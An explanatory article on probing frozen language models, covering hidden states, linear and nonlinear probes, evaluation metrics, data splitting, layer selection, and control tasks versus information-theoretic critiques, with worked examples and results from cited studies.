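# Probing Frozen Language Models: What Their Hidden States Reveal and How It Changes with Model Size

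## Background: hidden states, frozen models and probes

Probing is a method for studying what information a neural network carries in its activations, the numbers it computes on the way from input to output. A researcher runs text through a language model that has finished training, records some of its activations, and trains a much smaller model, called a probe, to predict a property of the text from them. If the probe's predictions remain accurate on examples outside its training data, the property is *decodable* from the activations. Researchers have probed for parts of speech, grammaticality, the latitude of cities and the truth of statements, although the language models were not trained to predict any of these properties.

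### From text to hidden states

A language model works on tokens, which are whole words, pieces of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. A tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, and the model looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. The model looks up the same vector for "walk" in every sentence.

The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from the vectors of other tokens, and a small feed-forward network, the MLP, then transforms each token's vector on its own. Both parts add their output to the vector instead of replacing it. Leaving out some rescaling steps, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, write layer k as

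h′ₖ = hₖ₋₁ + Attnₖ(hₖ₋₁)

hₖ = h′ₖ + MLPₖ(h′ₖ)

where h₀ holds the looked-up vectors. The vector for one token after one layer is a *hidden state*. The number of entries in it is the model's *width*, and *model size* is the number of parameters, the weights that training adjusts. Width grows more slowly than size. Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone Was Right*, worked with three models of the Pythia family that have 160 million, 410 million and 1.4 billion parameters; their widths are 768, 1,024 and 2,048. A probe on the largest of these therefore gets almost three times as many inputs as a probe on the smallest, which complicates any comparison between them.

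A ten-token sentence in a 32-layer model produces 320 hidden states, so a probing result is hard to interpret without knowing which token and layer it comes from. For example, in *Gemma-2-2B*, a small Google model, the probes in *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) identified a word's dictionary form with 0.94 accuracy at the bottom of the network and 0.51 at the top. Their accuracy for the word's inflection (such as plural or past tense) was about 0.94 at both ends.

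In pretraining, the model's only task is to predict text. At each position it assigns a probability to every token that might come next, and training adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the token that did. Iyer and Shani (2026) point out in *Every Part Has Its Role* that this objective treats "coach" and "trainer" as distinct targets, however close their meanings are. Nobody supplies labels for nouns or verbs. López-Otal, Gracia and colleagues (2025) observe in *Linguistic Interpretability of Transformer-based Language Models* that nobody directly controls how the model arranges its internal vectors either. Chat models are trained further on instructions and human preferences, but that stage does not normally include grammatical labels.

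A *frozen* model is a trained model whose weights stay fixed while the probe trains. If the weights could change, the language model could learn the property during the experiment, and a good score would not be evidence of what its hidden states held beforehand. López-Otal and colleagues similarly limited their review of 160 studies to unmodified pretrained models because they wanted to know what pretraining alone had produced.

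### A probe for part of speech

"Walk" is a noun in "She took a walk" and a verb in "They walk home", but its looked-up vector is the same in both sentences. After a few layers, attention has mixed in information from "took a" or "They", so the two hidden states differ. A probe tests whether a simple rule can identify the part of speech from these hidden states.

To find out, a researcher takes a few thousand sentences in which linguists have tagged every word, runs them through the frozen model, and stores each word's hidden state at some layer together with its tag. The probe trains on one portion of these pairs and predicts the tags of the rest. For the choice between noun and verb, a linear probe computes a weighted sum of the entries of the hidden state,

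score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_d h_d + b

and predicts "noun" if the score is above zero. Here d is the width, and the weights w and the offset b are all that the probe has to learn. On the smallest Pythia model that makes 769 numbers, against 160 million frozen ones. With more than two tags the probe computes one such sum per tag and picks the highest. For the sentence "The cat meows for dinner", an example in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024), the correct output is determiner, noun, verb, preposition, noun.

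Such a probe can only work on new words if the hidden states of different verbs have something in common. Houghton and colleagues split the average hidden state of a word in a given class into a part specific to the word, a part shared by the whole class, and a remainder specific to the combination, such as "walk" as a verb. They found this remainder in all six language models they examined, and it grew from layer to layer. A probe can therefore use the shared verb component, but that component is only part of what the model represents about "walk" as a verb.

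The order in which a model processes text also limits what a probe can find. In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) give the example "love is blind", in which only the context shows that "love" is a noun. They probed BERT, a 2018 model in which every token's hidden state draws on the words on both sides. Most current models process text from left to right, so their hidden state for "love" contains nothing about "is blind", and no probe on that token could recover the missing context. Researchers probing for a property of a whole text therefore often use the hidden state of its last token.

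### Four claims about one property

If the probe tags 97 percent of the unseen words correctly, a paper might report that the model "knows" parts of speech. That claim could mean any of four things.

| Claim | Example: "walk" in "She took a walk" | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| The property can be worked out from the input text | The words "took a walk" settle that it is a noun | A predictor with access only to the text succeeds |
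| The property is decodable from the hidden states | A linear probe predicts "noun" | Probe scores on unseen examples |
| The model uses it | Altering the noun information changes the model's next-word predictions | An intervention on the hidden states |
| The model says it | Asked for the part of speech, the model answers "noun" | The model's output |

The first two claims are closely related. The model computes its hidden states from the text by a fixed procedure, and processing cannot add information, a result known as the data-processing inequality. Therefore I(T;R) ≤ I(T;S), where T is the tag, R is the hidden states, S is the sentence, and I is mutual information (how much learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another). Pimentel and colleagues argue that the two quantities are equal, because two different sentences practically never produce exactly the same hidden states, so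 one could in principle recover the sentence from them.

The claim that a hidden state contains some piece of information is nearly empty, since it holds for anything the text determines. A probe measures how easily a given kind of predictor can extract that information. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) illustrates the difference by comparing a photograph of a lion with a raw dump of an image file's bytes. The dump contains more information, but only the photograph would let someone recognize the lion in time to escape. "Decodable" therefore always means "decodable by this kind of probe", and a low score does not show that the information is absent, because a probe on another layer or a more flexible probe might recover it.

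The first claim also has a stricter, practical version. The name "Nairobi" determines a latitude, but only a predictor that has learned some geography can supply it. A predictor needs to learn very little to supply a part of speech, because most words nearly always have the same one. Pimentel and colleagues compared BERT's hidden states with a control that used only the word's identity. In six of the eleven languages they tried, the hidden states gave no higher estimate of information about the part-of-speech tag than the control did. A high tagging score can thus come mostly from recognising the word.

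The probing procedure does not connect the second claim to the third, because the researcher fits the probe after the model has finished training, and the model's later layers need not depend on the direction the probe finds. Barez and colleagues mention leftover information from earlier processing that no later step uses. Philosophers also separate the two claims. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses three criteria that Harding proposed in 2023 for saying that a system represents something. One is that the system uses the information to perform its task. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), David Chalmers considers it a general problem that probing relies on what information is present rather than on whether the model uses it, and he thinks interventions on the activations can partly solve this problem.

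The fourth claim can be false even when the second is true. In *Structured but Silent*, Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) sorted user requests by three yes-or-no questions: whether the request needs outside information, whether it needs computation or reasoning, and whether it changes something in the world. Linear probes on Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, got all three answers right for 94.02 percent of the test requests. When asked in words, the same model got all three right for 68.04 percent, compared with 12.5 percent for random guessing. Some of this gap is probably because the probes were trained on 1,600 labelled requests, while the prompt contained four examples, and the labels follow conventions that are hard to guess. For example, a request to "find a hotel" counts as changing nothing, even if the user plainly means to book one. The result shows that a model's verbal answers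 can be much less accurate than a probe's, but not that the model had the answer and failed to express it.

Hidden states can reveal what a model is about to say, so a probe meant to detect another property may detect the forthcoming answer instead. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) fitted one set of probes for a model's knowledge of whether a mathematical problem is solvable and another for what the model says about it. Both sets did far better than chance, and the second scored higher in every model.

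In the literature, "knowledge" can refer to several of these claims. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's knowledge of a fact as the share of correct-incorrect answer pairs in which a scoring method ranks the correct answer higher. The scoring method can be a probe, which makes this a claim about decodability, or the model's own output probabilities. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) counts a fact as known only if the model answers questions about it correctly across different phrasings, which is a claim about the model's output. For the same model, a fact could count as known under one definition but not the other. Below, "knowledge" always refers to one of the four claims in the table, and the text specifies which one.

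### Where the method came from

Researchers were already training classifiers on fixed word vectors in 2015. The term "probe" comes from Alain and Bengio, who attached linear classifiers to the layers of image-recognition networks and compared them to thermometers because they take a reading without affecting the network. In one network, ResNet-50, probe error fell from 0.99 at the input to 0.31 after the last block of layers. These probes predicted the same image classes that the network was trained to predict. Researchers working on language instead probed for properties outside the training objective. In *Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks*, Adi, Kermany and colleagues (2016) tested vectors that represent whole sentences. They could tell which of two words came first 70 percent of the time from a plain average of word vectors, even though averaging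 discards word order. They explained that some words tend to come before others in ordinary English. Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018), in *What you can cram into a single vector*, extended the approach to ten tasks, from sentence length to verb tense, with stricter controls on such cues.

*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2022) reviewed the published criticisms of probing. Studies had no agreed baselines, and their results depended on the dataset. A flexible probe could memorise its training examples, though control tasks with random labels help to detect this. Researchers could find only the properties they had thought to look for, and a correlation between hidden states and a property did not show that the model used that property. Belinkov still recommended probing for relative claims, such as whether a property is easier to extract from one representation than from another.

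### Accuracy, AUROC and R-squared

*Accuracy* is the share of predictions that are correct. A probe that labels 88 of 100 words correctly has an accuracy of 0.88. But if 80 of those words are nouns, a rule that always answers "noun" scores 0.80, so accuracy is hard to interpret without the frequency of the most common class.

*AUROC* (or AUC) is the probability that a random positive example scores above a random negative one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. With nouns as the positive class, if two nouns score 0.9 and 0.4 and two verbs score 0.6 and 0.2, the noun scores higher in three of the four noun-verb pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Accuracy on the same four words, with a cut-off of 0.5, is only 0.5. AUROC does not depend on the cut-off, which helps when a probe is applied to new data and its scores all shift up or down. *Probe error*, used to compare model sizes,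 is 1 minus AUROC, or 0.25 in this example.

*R-squared* measures how well a probe predicts a quantity, such as latitude or a date. It equals 1 minus the sum of squared errors divided by the sum of the true values' squared distances from their mean. If three cities are at latitudes 10, 20 and 30 and the probe predicts 12, 20 and 28, R-squared is 1 − 8/200 = 0.96. Guessing the mean every time gives 0, and a probe that does worse than that on unseen examples gets a negative score.

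## Fitting a probe, step by step

To fit a probe, a researcher defines a property, labels examples for it and runs the frozen model on them. The researcher then chooses a token position, a layer and a kind of probe, splits the data, fits the probe and scores it on unseen examples. Standard software does the fitting, and the meaning of the score depends mostly on the other steps.

### Labelling examples

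The definition of a probing task has to specify exactly what one example is. In *Morphosyntactic Probing of Multilingual BERT Models*, Acs, Hamerlik and colleagues (2023) defined a task as a language, a part of speech and a grammatical feature. In their task on English verb tense, one example is the sentence "I read your letter yesterday" with "read" as the target word and "past" as the label. They took labels from grammatically annotated text and built 247 tasks in 42 languages. They also kept the classes within a ratio of 3 to 1, so that always guessing the larger class in a two-class task could not score above 75 percent.

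Labels are easy to produce when a computer can check the property. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, Di Cicco (2026) asked whether a probe can predict the correctness of a model's code before the model writes any of it. Di Cicco had Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba, attempt 444 programming tasks and labelled each attempt by whether the code passed the task's tests. About 40 percent of the attempts passed.

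Labels from another language model need checking by hand. In *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict*, Yen (2026) had one model split biographies into single claims and a second model flag claims where the first had replaced a year in the text with one it had learned in training. Under one prompt, the second model flagged ten claims. Yen read them and found only one real case. Most of the other nine were sentence fragments, so a probe trained on labels like these could learn to detect fragments instead of replaced years.

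### Running the model and choosing a token

If we save one hidden state per example, each layer gives a table with n rows and d columns, where n is the number of examples and d is the model's width.

Small changes to the input can affect a probe's results. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, probed Meta's Llama 2 models for the coordinates of places. Putting ten random tokens before a place's name made the probe clearly worse, while asking for the coordinates in the prompt made almost no difference. Yen's input had two start tokens because the chat template inserted one and the tokenizer added another. With both tokens present, a probe on the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model scored an AUROC of 0.534, close to chance. Removing the duplicate changed both the selected layer and the score.

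Which token to read depends on the property. When the tokenizer splits a word into pieces, the last piece is usually the best choice for probing a property of that word. Acs and colleagues compared the first and last pieces on development data, and the last piece worked better in 98 percent of tasks, probably because many languages mark grammar in word endings. In a model that processes text from left to right, the last piece is also the first position that has access to the whole word.

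To probe a whole statement, researchers often use the hidden state at its closing punctuation mark. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) found that hidden states at the last word sometimes clustered by that word, so statements ending in "China" were grouped together whether they were true or false. Gurnee and Tegmark predicted the dates of news headlines more accurately when they added a period and probed its hidden state. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) used the last token of each sentence, generally punctuation. Di Cicco's probe had to predict something that had not happened yet, so it used the last token of the prompt.

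The alternative is to average over all n tokens of a text:

score = (1/n) Σⱼ w·hⱼ + b

Because the probe is linear, averaging its scores across tokens is the same as scoring the average hidden state. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) includes this design among its baselines, and *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) chose averaging after comparing it with using only the last token. Averaging avoids relying on one position, but it dilutes a signal that appears on only a few tokens of a long text.

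### Choosing a layer

The last layer is a poor default for a probe. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) probed every layer of GPT-2 Small and BERT for social bias. On its harder, mixed data, the last layer always scored below the best layer, by 0.9 to 6.0 points of AUROC. The best layer was often the first or second, which is consistent with the bias being detectable from single words. But when Gurnee and Tegmark probed for the coordinates of places, R-squared rose through the first half of the network and then leveled off. Researchers therefore normally fit one probe per layer and compare the results.

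Acs and colleagues avoided choosing a layer by training the probe on a weighted sum of all layers and learning the weights along with the probe. Single upper layers did about as well as the sum, and the lowest layers did about 10 percentage points worse. A weighted sum is convenient for getting one score per model, but it reveals less about where in the network the property becomes decodable.

The best layer for one kind of data may not be the best for another. Yen trained probes on question-answering passages, some of which had a false answer swapped in, and applied them to the biographies. On held-out passages, accuracy was 0.88 at layer 20 and 0.82 at layer 28. On the biographies, AUROC was only 0.63 at layer 20 but 0.98 at layer 28. Some of that reversal may be luck, since random directions at layer 28 also scored as high as 0.91.

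### Four kinds of probe

For a yes-or-no property the usual choice is logistic regression. It turns the weighted sum into a probability,

p = σ(w·x + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

and finds the weights w and offset b that minimise

−(1/N) Σᵢ [yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ)] + λ‖w‖²

over N training examples. Here x is the hidden state, usually after rescaling, and yᵢ is the label, 0 or 1. The first term is small when the probe assigns high probability to the correct labels. The second penalises large weights, and λ sets how heavily.

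*RAPTOR* (Gao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) explains why probes need the penalty. Hidden states often have about as many entries as there are training examples, or more, so a weighted sum of the entries can often separate the training classes perfectly. Once it does, doubling all the weights pushes every probability closer to its label, so the first term keeps falling and the weights grow without limit. The penalty keeps the best weights finite.

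For a number, such as a latitude, the counterpart is ridge regression. With the hidden states as the rows of a matrix A and the true values in Y, it minimises

‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖²

and the solution has an exact formula, W = (AᵀA + λI)⁻¹AᵀY, where I is the identity matrix. This version has no offset, so A and Y should be centred on their means first.

A difference-in-means probe needs no optimisation at all. Its direction is θ = μ₁ − μ₀, the mean hidden state of class 1 minus that of class 0. A common rule predicts class 1 when

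θ·h > θ·(μ₁ + μ₀)/2

so the threshold is the score of the point halfway between the two means. Marks and Tegmark argue that this direction can be a better guess at how the model represents truth than the one from logistic regression. Suppose some other property varies in the data along a direction that partly overlaps with truth. Logistic regression tilts its weights to cancel the interference, which helps it classify similar data but moves it away from the truth direction. If classification is the goal, one can put the tilt back by scoring with θᵀΣ⁻¹h, where Σ is the covariance of the hidden states around their class means. This is linear discriminant analysis, a method from 1936.

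The fourth option is a small neural network with one hidden layer,

W₂ ReLU(W₁x + b₁) + b₂

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. It can pick up properties that no weighted sum captures. It also has far more capacity to memorise. Gurnee and Tegmark used 256 hidden units; for a model of width 8,192 that makes about 2.1 million weights, against 8,192 per predicted number for the linear probe. (Relations between words, such as distance in a parse tree, call for another design, the structural probe.)

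In practice the choice between a linear probe and a small network has often mattered little. Acs and colleagues worked with multilingual BERT and XLM-RoBERTa, two models from 2018 and 2019, and by default used a hidden layer of 50 units. They then tried removing the ReLU, removing the hidden layer, doubling its size and adding a second one. Averaged over the 247 tasks, every variant came within 0.25 percentage points of the default, which scored about 90 percent on multilingual BERT. An average can hide differences on single tasks, but comparisons on other models and properties mostly agree:

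- For places around the world, Gurnee and Tegmark got an R-squared of 0.911 with ridge regression and 0.926 with the network on the largest Llama 2 model. For places in New York City the network did worse, 0.312 against 0.359.
- *Refit the Probe* (2026), which tested parity and bracket-matching tasks, found that a network improved on the linear probe by at most 0.75 percentage points.
- *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) reports a larger gain, 0.037 AUROC on average, for the truth of medical statements.

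Tuning can matter more than the kind of probe. Gao and colleagues tested six models on six datasets, choosing the layer that did best on validation data. Logistic regression with a tuned λ averaged 86.64 percent accuracy, and a more elaborate nonlinear method averaged 86.37. Logistic regression with a fixed λ scored about 3 points lower, and difference-in-means with the halfway threshold scored about 4 points lower. However, difference-in-means gave more stable directions when the researchers dropped a random fifth of the examples. Tuned logistic regression is therefore a sensible default for measuring decodability, and difference-in-means is attractive when the researcher wants the direction itself, for example to intervene on the model.

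### A worked example

For example, in a model of width 2, two class 1 examples might have hidden states (2, 1) and (3, 2), and two class 0 examples might have (0, 1) and (1, 0). The class means are (2.5, 1.5) and (0.5, 0.5), so the difference-in-means direction is (2, 1). The point halfway between the means is (1.5, 1), and its score, 2 × 1.5 + 1 × 1 = 4, is the threshold. The training examples score 5, 8, 1 and 2, all on the correct side of the threshold. A new state (2, 0.5) scores 2 × 2 + 1 × 0.5 = 4.5, so the probe puts it in class 1.

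Logistic regression with a very small penalty, fitted to the same four points, finds a different direction. It approaches the boundary with the widest gap to the nearest examples on either side, which here has direction (1, 1) and threshold 2. The new state scores 2.5 and again falls in class 1. But the two probes classify (1, 1.5) differently: difference-in-means scores it 3.5, below its threshold of 4, while logistic regression scores it 2.5, above its threshold of 2. Both probes fit the training data perfectly, so only more labelled examples could show which one is right.

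### Splitting the data

The researcher needs a training set to fit the weights, a validation set to choose settings such as λ and the layer, and a test set for the final score. Gao and colleagues used 64, 16 and 20 percent of their examples for these sets, respectively. With little data, cross-validation can replace the validation set. The researcher divides the training data into, say, five parts, fits the probe on four, scores it on the fifth, and repeats this until each part has been used once for scoring.

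A random split of sentences puts many of the same words in the training and test data, so the probe can score well by recognising words it has already seen. *Measuring Memorization Effect in Word-Level Neural Networks Probing* (2020) tested for this in a Czech-to-English translation model by comparing words that appeared in the probe's training sentences with similar words that did not. A linear probe on the looked-up word vectors, trained on 50 sentences, tagged 98.5 percent of the seen words correctly and 74.3 percent of the unseen ones. On the hidden states at the end of the model's encoder, which also reflect context, the gap was 3.3 points, and it vanished with 30,000 training sentences. A probe with a hidden layer still had a gap of 1.6 points with 30,000 sentences. A lower score on unseen words is therefore a symptom of memorisation, and the drop is largest with few training examples.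 Acs and colleagues prevented the problem by allowing each target word in only one of their three sets.

Training and test sets can share more than words. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) points out that "dog" and "Dog" can land on opposite sides of a split, and repeats its analysis with such variants grouped together. In *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026), the shared element is a person who is the subject of several questions in the dataset. Splitting neighbouring positions in one sequence between the two sets can also inflate test scores. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) gave models sequences from random processes and probed for the probabilities an ideal observer would assign to the process's hidden state. When the test positions formed one unbroken block instead of being chosen at random, the median R-squared fell only from 0.986 to 0.970, but the R-squared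 for one process in Qwen3.5-9B fell from 0.88 to 0.64.

Leakage can also lower a score. Yen's passages came in pairs, two versions of one example with opposite labels. A random split often put one version in the training set and the other in the test set, where it was nearly a copy of a training passage but had the opposite label. Accuracy at layer 8 was 0.244, far below the 0.5 expected from guessing. It was 0.56 when Yen kept each pair on the same side of the split.

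### Fitting and scoring

Before fitting, researchers usually standardise each entry of the hidden state by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Otherwise the penalty falls less heavily on entries with large values, which need only small weights to affect the score. The means and standard deviations should come from the training set alone, and *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) reuses them on its validation and test data. The researcher then fits the probe for a range of λ values, often spaced by factors of ten, and keeps the probe that does best on validation data.

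The layer must also be chosen on validation data. Suppose a model has 32 layers, a probe on each has a true AUROC of 0.80, and each test score has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.02. The highest test score will then average about 0.84, although no layer is better than any other. Real layers share much of their error, so the inflation is usually smaller. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) found that choosing the layer on test data added between 0.001 and 0.019 to accuracy.

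The inflation can be much larger. *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026), which probed models of brain recordings instead of text, found an average inflation of 0.034 and a maximum of 0.191. In 9 of 36 comparisons, a middle layer beat the model's output when the researchers chose the layer on test data but fell behind when they chose it on validation data. The usual sign of this problem is a "best layer" that changes or loses its lead on a fresh split. Some papers deliberately choose the layer on the evaluation data. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) does so and fairly describes the result as the strongest decodable signal, but such a figure is not comparable with one from a layer fixed in advance.

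One remedy is to select the layer by cross-validation within the training data. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) does this across 32 layers with difference-in-means probes, because they are quick to compute, and takes the earliest layer with the top score. Di Cicco repeated the whole procedure 50 times, each time using cross-validation on 80 percent of the tasks to choose λ and one of the top eight layers, then testing once on the remaining 20 percent. The mean AUROC was 0.881, with a 95 percent interval of ±0.008. This probably understates the uncertainty about new tasks, since all 50 splits use the same 444 tasks. Layer 30 was chosen most often, but in only 16 of the 50 rounds, and the eight layers' cross-validation scores differed by at most 0.005. The data therefore support the claim that the upper layers predict success, but not that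 layer 30 does so better than the others. Prompt length alone reached an AUROC of 0.657, so part of the signal may come from the text.

### A probe that predicts only one class

In *Lost in State Space*, Wagh and Singh (2026) probed a frozen 130-million-parameter model built on Mamba, an alternative to the transformer that carries a running state forward from token to token. They trained a probe with one hidden layer on the raw state after the last token to tell acceptable English sentences from unacceptable ones. After ten passes through the training data, the probe labelled all 1,043 validation sentences acceptable, including the 322 unacceptable ones.

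The probe collapsed to predicting the larger class every time, but it still got 721 of the 1,043 answers right, and that 69 percent accuracy alone would have looked like a modest success. The Matthews correlation, which measures agreement between predicted and true labels and is 0 for a probe that always gives the same answer, was 0.000 in all three runs. A table of predicted against true classes also shows the collapse clearly, as does an accuracy that exactly equals the share of the larger class.

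The information was still in the model, because probes on the outputs that Mamba computes from its state reached correlations of about 0.25 on the same sentences. Wagh and Singh attribute the collapse to the raw states pointing in almost the same direction for every sentence, with an average cosine similarity of 0.9999 (1 means identical directions). This is probably not the full explanation, because one of the output-based readouts also had a similarity of 0.9999 on a separate benchmark, and its probe worked. A probe on the raw state also reached 79 percent accuracy in a single run on a sentiment task with nearly equal classes, which would be impossible if the state were the same for every sentence.

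The fitting procedure may be partly the cause. The probe rescales each hidden state separately but does not standardise each entry across sentences, so the differences between sentences stay small compared with what all the states share. Standardising with training-set statistics would remove the shared part. Another quick check would be to fit a difference-in-means probe to the same states, because it involves no iterative training that could get stuck.

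## Checking what the probe itself has learned

A probe is also a trained model, so its score reflects what it learned from the labels as well as what the hidden states contain. Suppose a probe tags 97 percent of words correctly. That score is much weaker evidence about the language model if the same kind of probe reaches 93 percent on meaningless labels or 94 percent on a network with random weights, and both have happened. Since 2018, researchers have proposed several checks, which measure different things and sometimes lead to opposite conclusions.

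### A linear probe can fit random labels

Take 2,000 hidden states from a model of width 4,096 and label each one by tossing a coin. To reproduce the labels, a linear probe needs weights w such that

w·hᵢ = yᵢ for i = 1, …, 2,000

where yᵢ is +1 for heads and −1 for tails. That makes 2,000 linear equations with 4,096 unknowns. If none of the hidden states is a weighted sum of the others, the equations have a solution for every possible sequence of tosses. The probe then scores 100 percent on its training data, although the labels have nothing to do with the text.

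Thomas Cover proved a more general result in 1965. It concerns p points in N dimensions that are in general position, meaning that any N or fewer of them are linearly independent. There are 2ᵖ ways to give the points two labels, and a weighted sum of the entries can separate

C(p, N) = 2 Σₖ (p−1 choose k), with k running from 0 to N − 1

of them. When p is at most N, the sum counts every subset of p − 1 objects, which makes 2ᵖ⁻¹, so C(p, N) = 2ᵖ and the probe can fit every labelling. An offset counts as one more dimension. For example, a probe with an offset on hidden states of width 2 has N = 3, and it can fit 14 of the 16 labellings of the corners of a square. The two that it cannot fit give diagonally opposite corners the same label and neighbouring corners different ones.

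With more points than dimensions, the share of labellings that the probe can fit stays near 1 for a while and then drops steeply around p = 2N. The lecture notes *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)* give the approximation

C(p, N)/2ᵖ ≈ ½ [1 + erf(N√(2/p) − √(p/2))]

where erf is the error function, an S-shaped curve from −1 to 1. For N = 4,096 the share is 99.95 percent at 7,900 points, 50 percent at 8,192 and 0.04 percent at 8,500. Real hidden states may not be in general position, and a penalty on the weights makes a perfect fit harder. Still, with a few thousand examples and a wide model, perfect training accuracy proves nothing.

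Testing on unseen examples reveals this kind of memorisation, because no probe can predict fresh coin tosses more than half the time, but it won't catch a probe that has memorised words found in both the training and test sentences.

### Control tasks and selectivity

To measure how much a probe can memorise in this way, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave words random labels. For part-of-speech tagging, they took each distinct word in the vocabulary and drew one of 45 tags for it, in proportion to how often each tag occurs in the real data. Every occurrence of the word then got that tag, whatever the context. "Walk" might become a preposition and "the" a plural noun. No language model could have learned these labels in pretraining, but a probe can learn them if it can recognise each word and memorise its tag. The measure they proposed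 is

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A probe can predict a word's control label better than chance only if it saw that word in training. If no word appears in both the training and test sets, as in the experiments by Acs and colleagues, control accuracy therefore falls to chance and selectivity adds no information.

Hewitt and Liang probed ELMo, a 2018 language model built from LSTMs, which are networks that process text one word at a time and carry a running state forward. ELMo has a layer of word vectors and two layers above it that take in context. Hewitt and Liang trained their probes on the first of these context layers, using about 40,000 sentences of newspaper text.

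They also tried a harder task, which was to find the word that each word depends on grammatically. In "She took a walk", for instance, "she" depends on "took". The control version assigns each distinct word one of three rules at random: always point to yourself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. Because this task involves pairs of words, the simplest probe is *bilinear*. It scores word j as the answer for word i by hⱼᵀAhᵢ, where A is a matrix of learned weights. The results, in percent, were:

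| Probe | Part of speech: real / control | Selectivity | Dependency: real / control | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear or bilinear | 97.2 / 71.2 | 26.0 | 89.0 / 82.4 | 6.6 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3 / 92.8 | 4.5 | 92.3 / 93.0 | −0.7 |
| Two hidden layers | 97.3 / 93.2 | 4.2 | 93.9 / 92.0 | 1.9 |

(The paper's text gives the bilinear probe a selectivity of 16.7, but that figure belongs to a variant trained with dropout, which randomly switches off entries during training.)

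For part of speech, adding a hidden layer of 1,000 units raised the probe's score by 0.1 points on the real task and by more than 21 on the control task. The small gain on the real task could easily come from memorisation. For dependencies, a hidden layer raised the real-task score by 3.3 points. That gain is harder to dismiss, and Hewitt and Liang concluded that a bilinear probe probably misses some of the syntactic information. But the probe with the hidden layer did slightly better on the control task's random rules than on the real task.

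Even the linear probe memorised tags for most of the words. Reducing a probe's capacity raised its selectivity. With 10 hidden units instead of 1,000, the network still tagged 97.2 percent of words correctly, but its control accuracy fell to 80.6 percent. Training on fewer sentences also raised selectivity for part of speech, which suggests that the real task takes fewer examples to learn than the random one. Dropout, then the usual way to limit a probe, left the one-layer network's selectivity almost unchanged at 4.1.

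Hewitt and Liang also compared the errors of the two kinds of probe. The larger probe often mistook singular names ending in "s", such as "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co.", for plurals. They suspect that it combined two separate cues, "is a name" and "looks plural", into a distinction that is not present in the hidden states. But the larger probe was better at telling adjectives from nouns in phrases like "rental equipment".

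### Which ELMo layer is better?

Earlier studies had found that ELMo's first context layer was better for part-of-speech tagging than its second. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe gave the same ranking, with 97.2 percent accuracy on the first layer and 96.6 percent on the second. But selectivity was higher on the second layer, at 31.4 compared with 26.0 on the first. They suggest that probes can recognise the word more easily from the first layer, because it is closer to the word vectors, and that recognising the word helps with tagging. If so, the first layer's higher accuracy would be weak evidence of how well it represents grammar.

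They also probed a version of ELMo whose context layers had random weights. A probe with one hidden layer reached 97.1 percent accuracy on this version, slightly more than the 97.0 percent it reached on ELMo's second layer. Accuracy alone therefore shows no benefit from training the second layer. But selectivity was 1.6 on the random version and 8.8 on the second layer, so the probes probably reached similar accuracy in different ways.

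The reversal is weaker for dependencies. The bilinear probe had a selectivity of 6.7 on the first layer and 6.2 on the second, and only the larger network had higher selectivity on the second layer. Selectivity can also rise without any improvement in how a layer represents grammar, if the layer makes words harder to recognise. The companion post *Designing and Interpreting Probes* describes the result as consistent with this explanation but not as confirmation of it.

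### The objection from information theory

Pimentel and colleagues reject the premise that a good probe should be bad at memorising. Their argument starts from the data-processing inequality and its consequence that the hidden states contain only as much information about a label as the text does. A probe's loss on unseen examples gives a lower bound on that information,

I(T;R) ≥ H(T) − L

where T is the tag, R is the hidden state, H(T) is the uncertainty about the tag before seeing anything, and L is the probe's average loss in bits. A better probe has a lower L and gives a tighter bound, so one should always use the best probe available, however large. On this view it makes no sense to ask whether the hidden states contain the property or the probe has learned the task, because learning the task is how one estimates the information.

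They also have specific objections to control tasks. "Love" can be a noun or a verb in English, but in a control task it always has the same tag, so the task lacks the ambiguity that makes tagging interesting. A lookup table with no learned weights solves it as well as anything can. Memorisation is also part of knowing a language, since people have to memorise what words mean. In the case of the plural names, the larger network was still more accurate overall, so choosing the weaker probe would lead to more misreadings.

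Instead of random labels they propose a *control function* c, which deliberately removes something from the hidden state. For example, c might discard the context and keep only the word's identity. The quantity of interest is then the gain,

G = I(T;R) − I(T;c(R))

In English, the uncertainty about the tag was 3.61 bits. A probe on BERT's hidden states reduced it to 0.23 bits, and one on fastText vectors, which are the same for a word in every context, reduced it to 0.39. The estimated gain from using BERT instead of fastText was 0.16 bits, or 4.4 percent of the initial uncertainty. For labels that name the grammatical relation between two words, such as subject or object, the estimated gain was 0.55 bits, or 12.2 percent.

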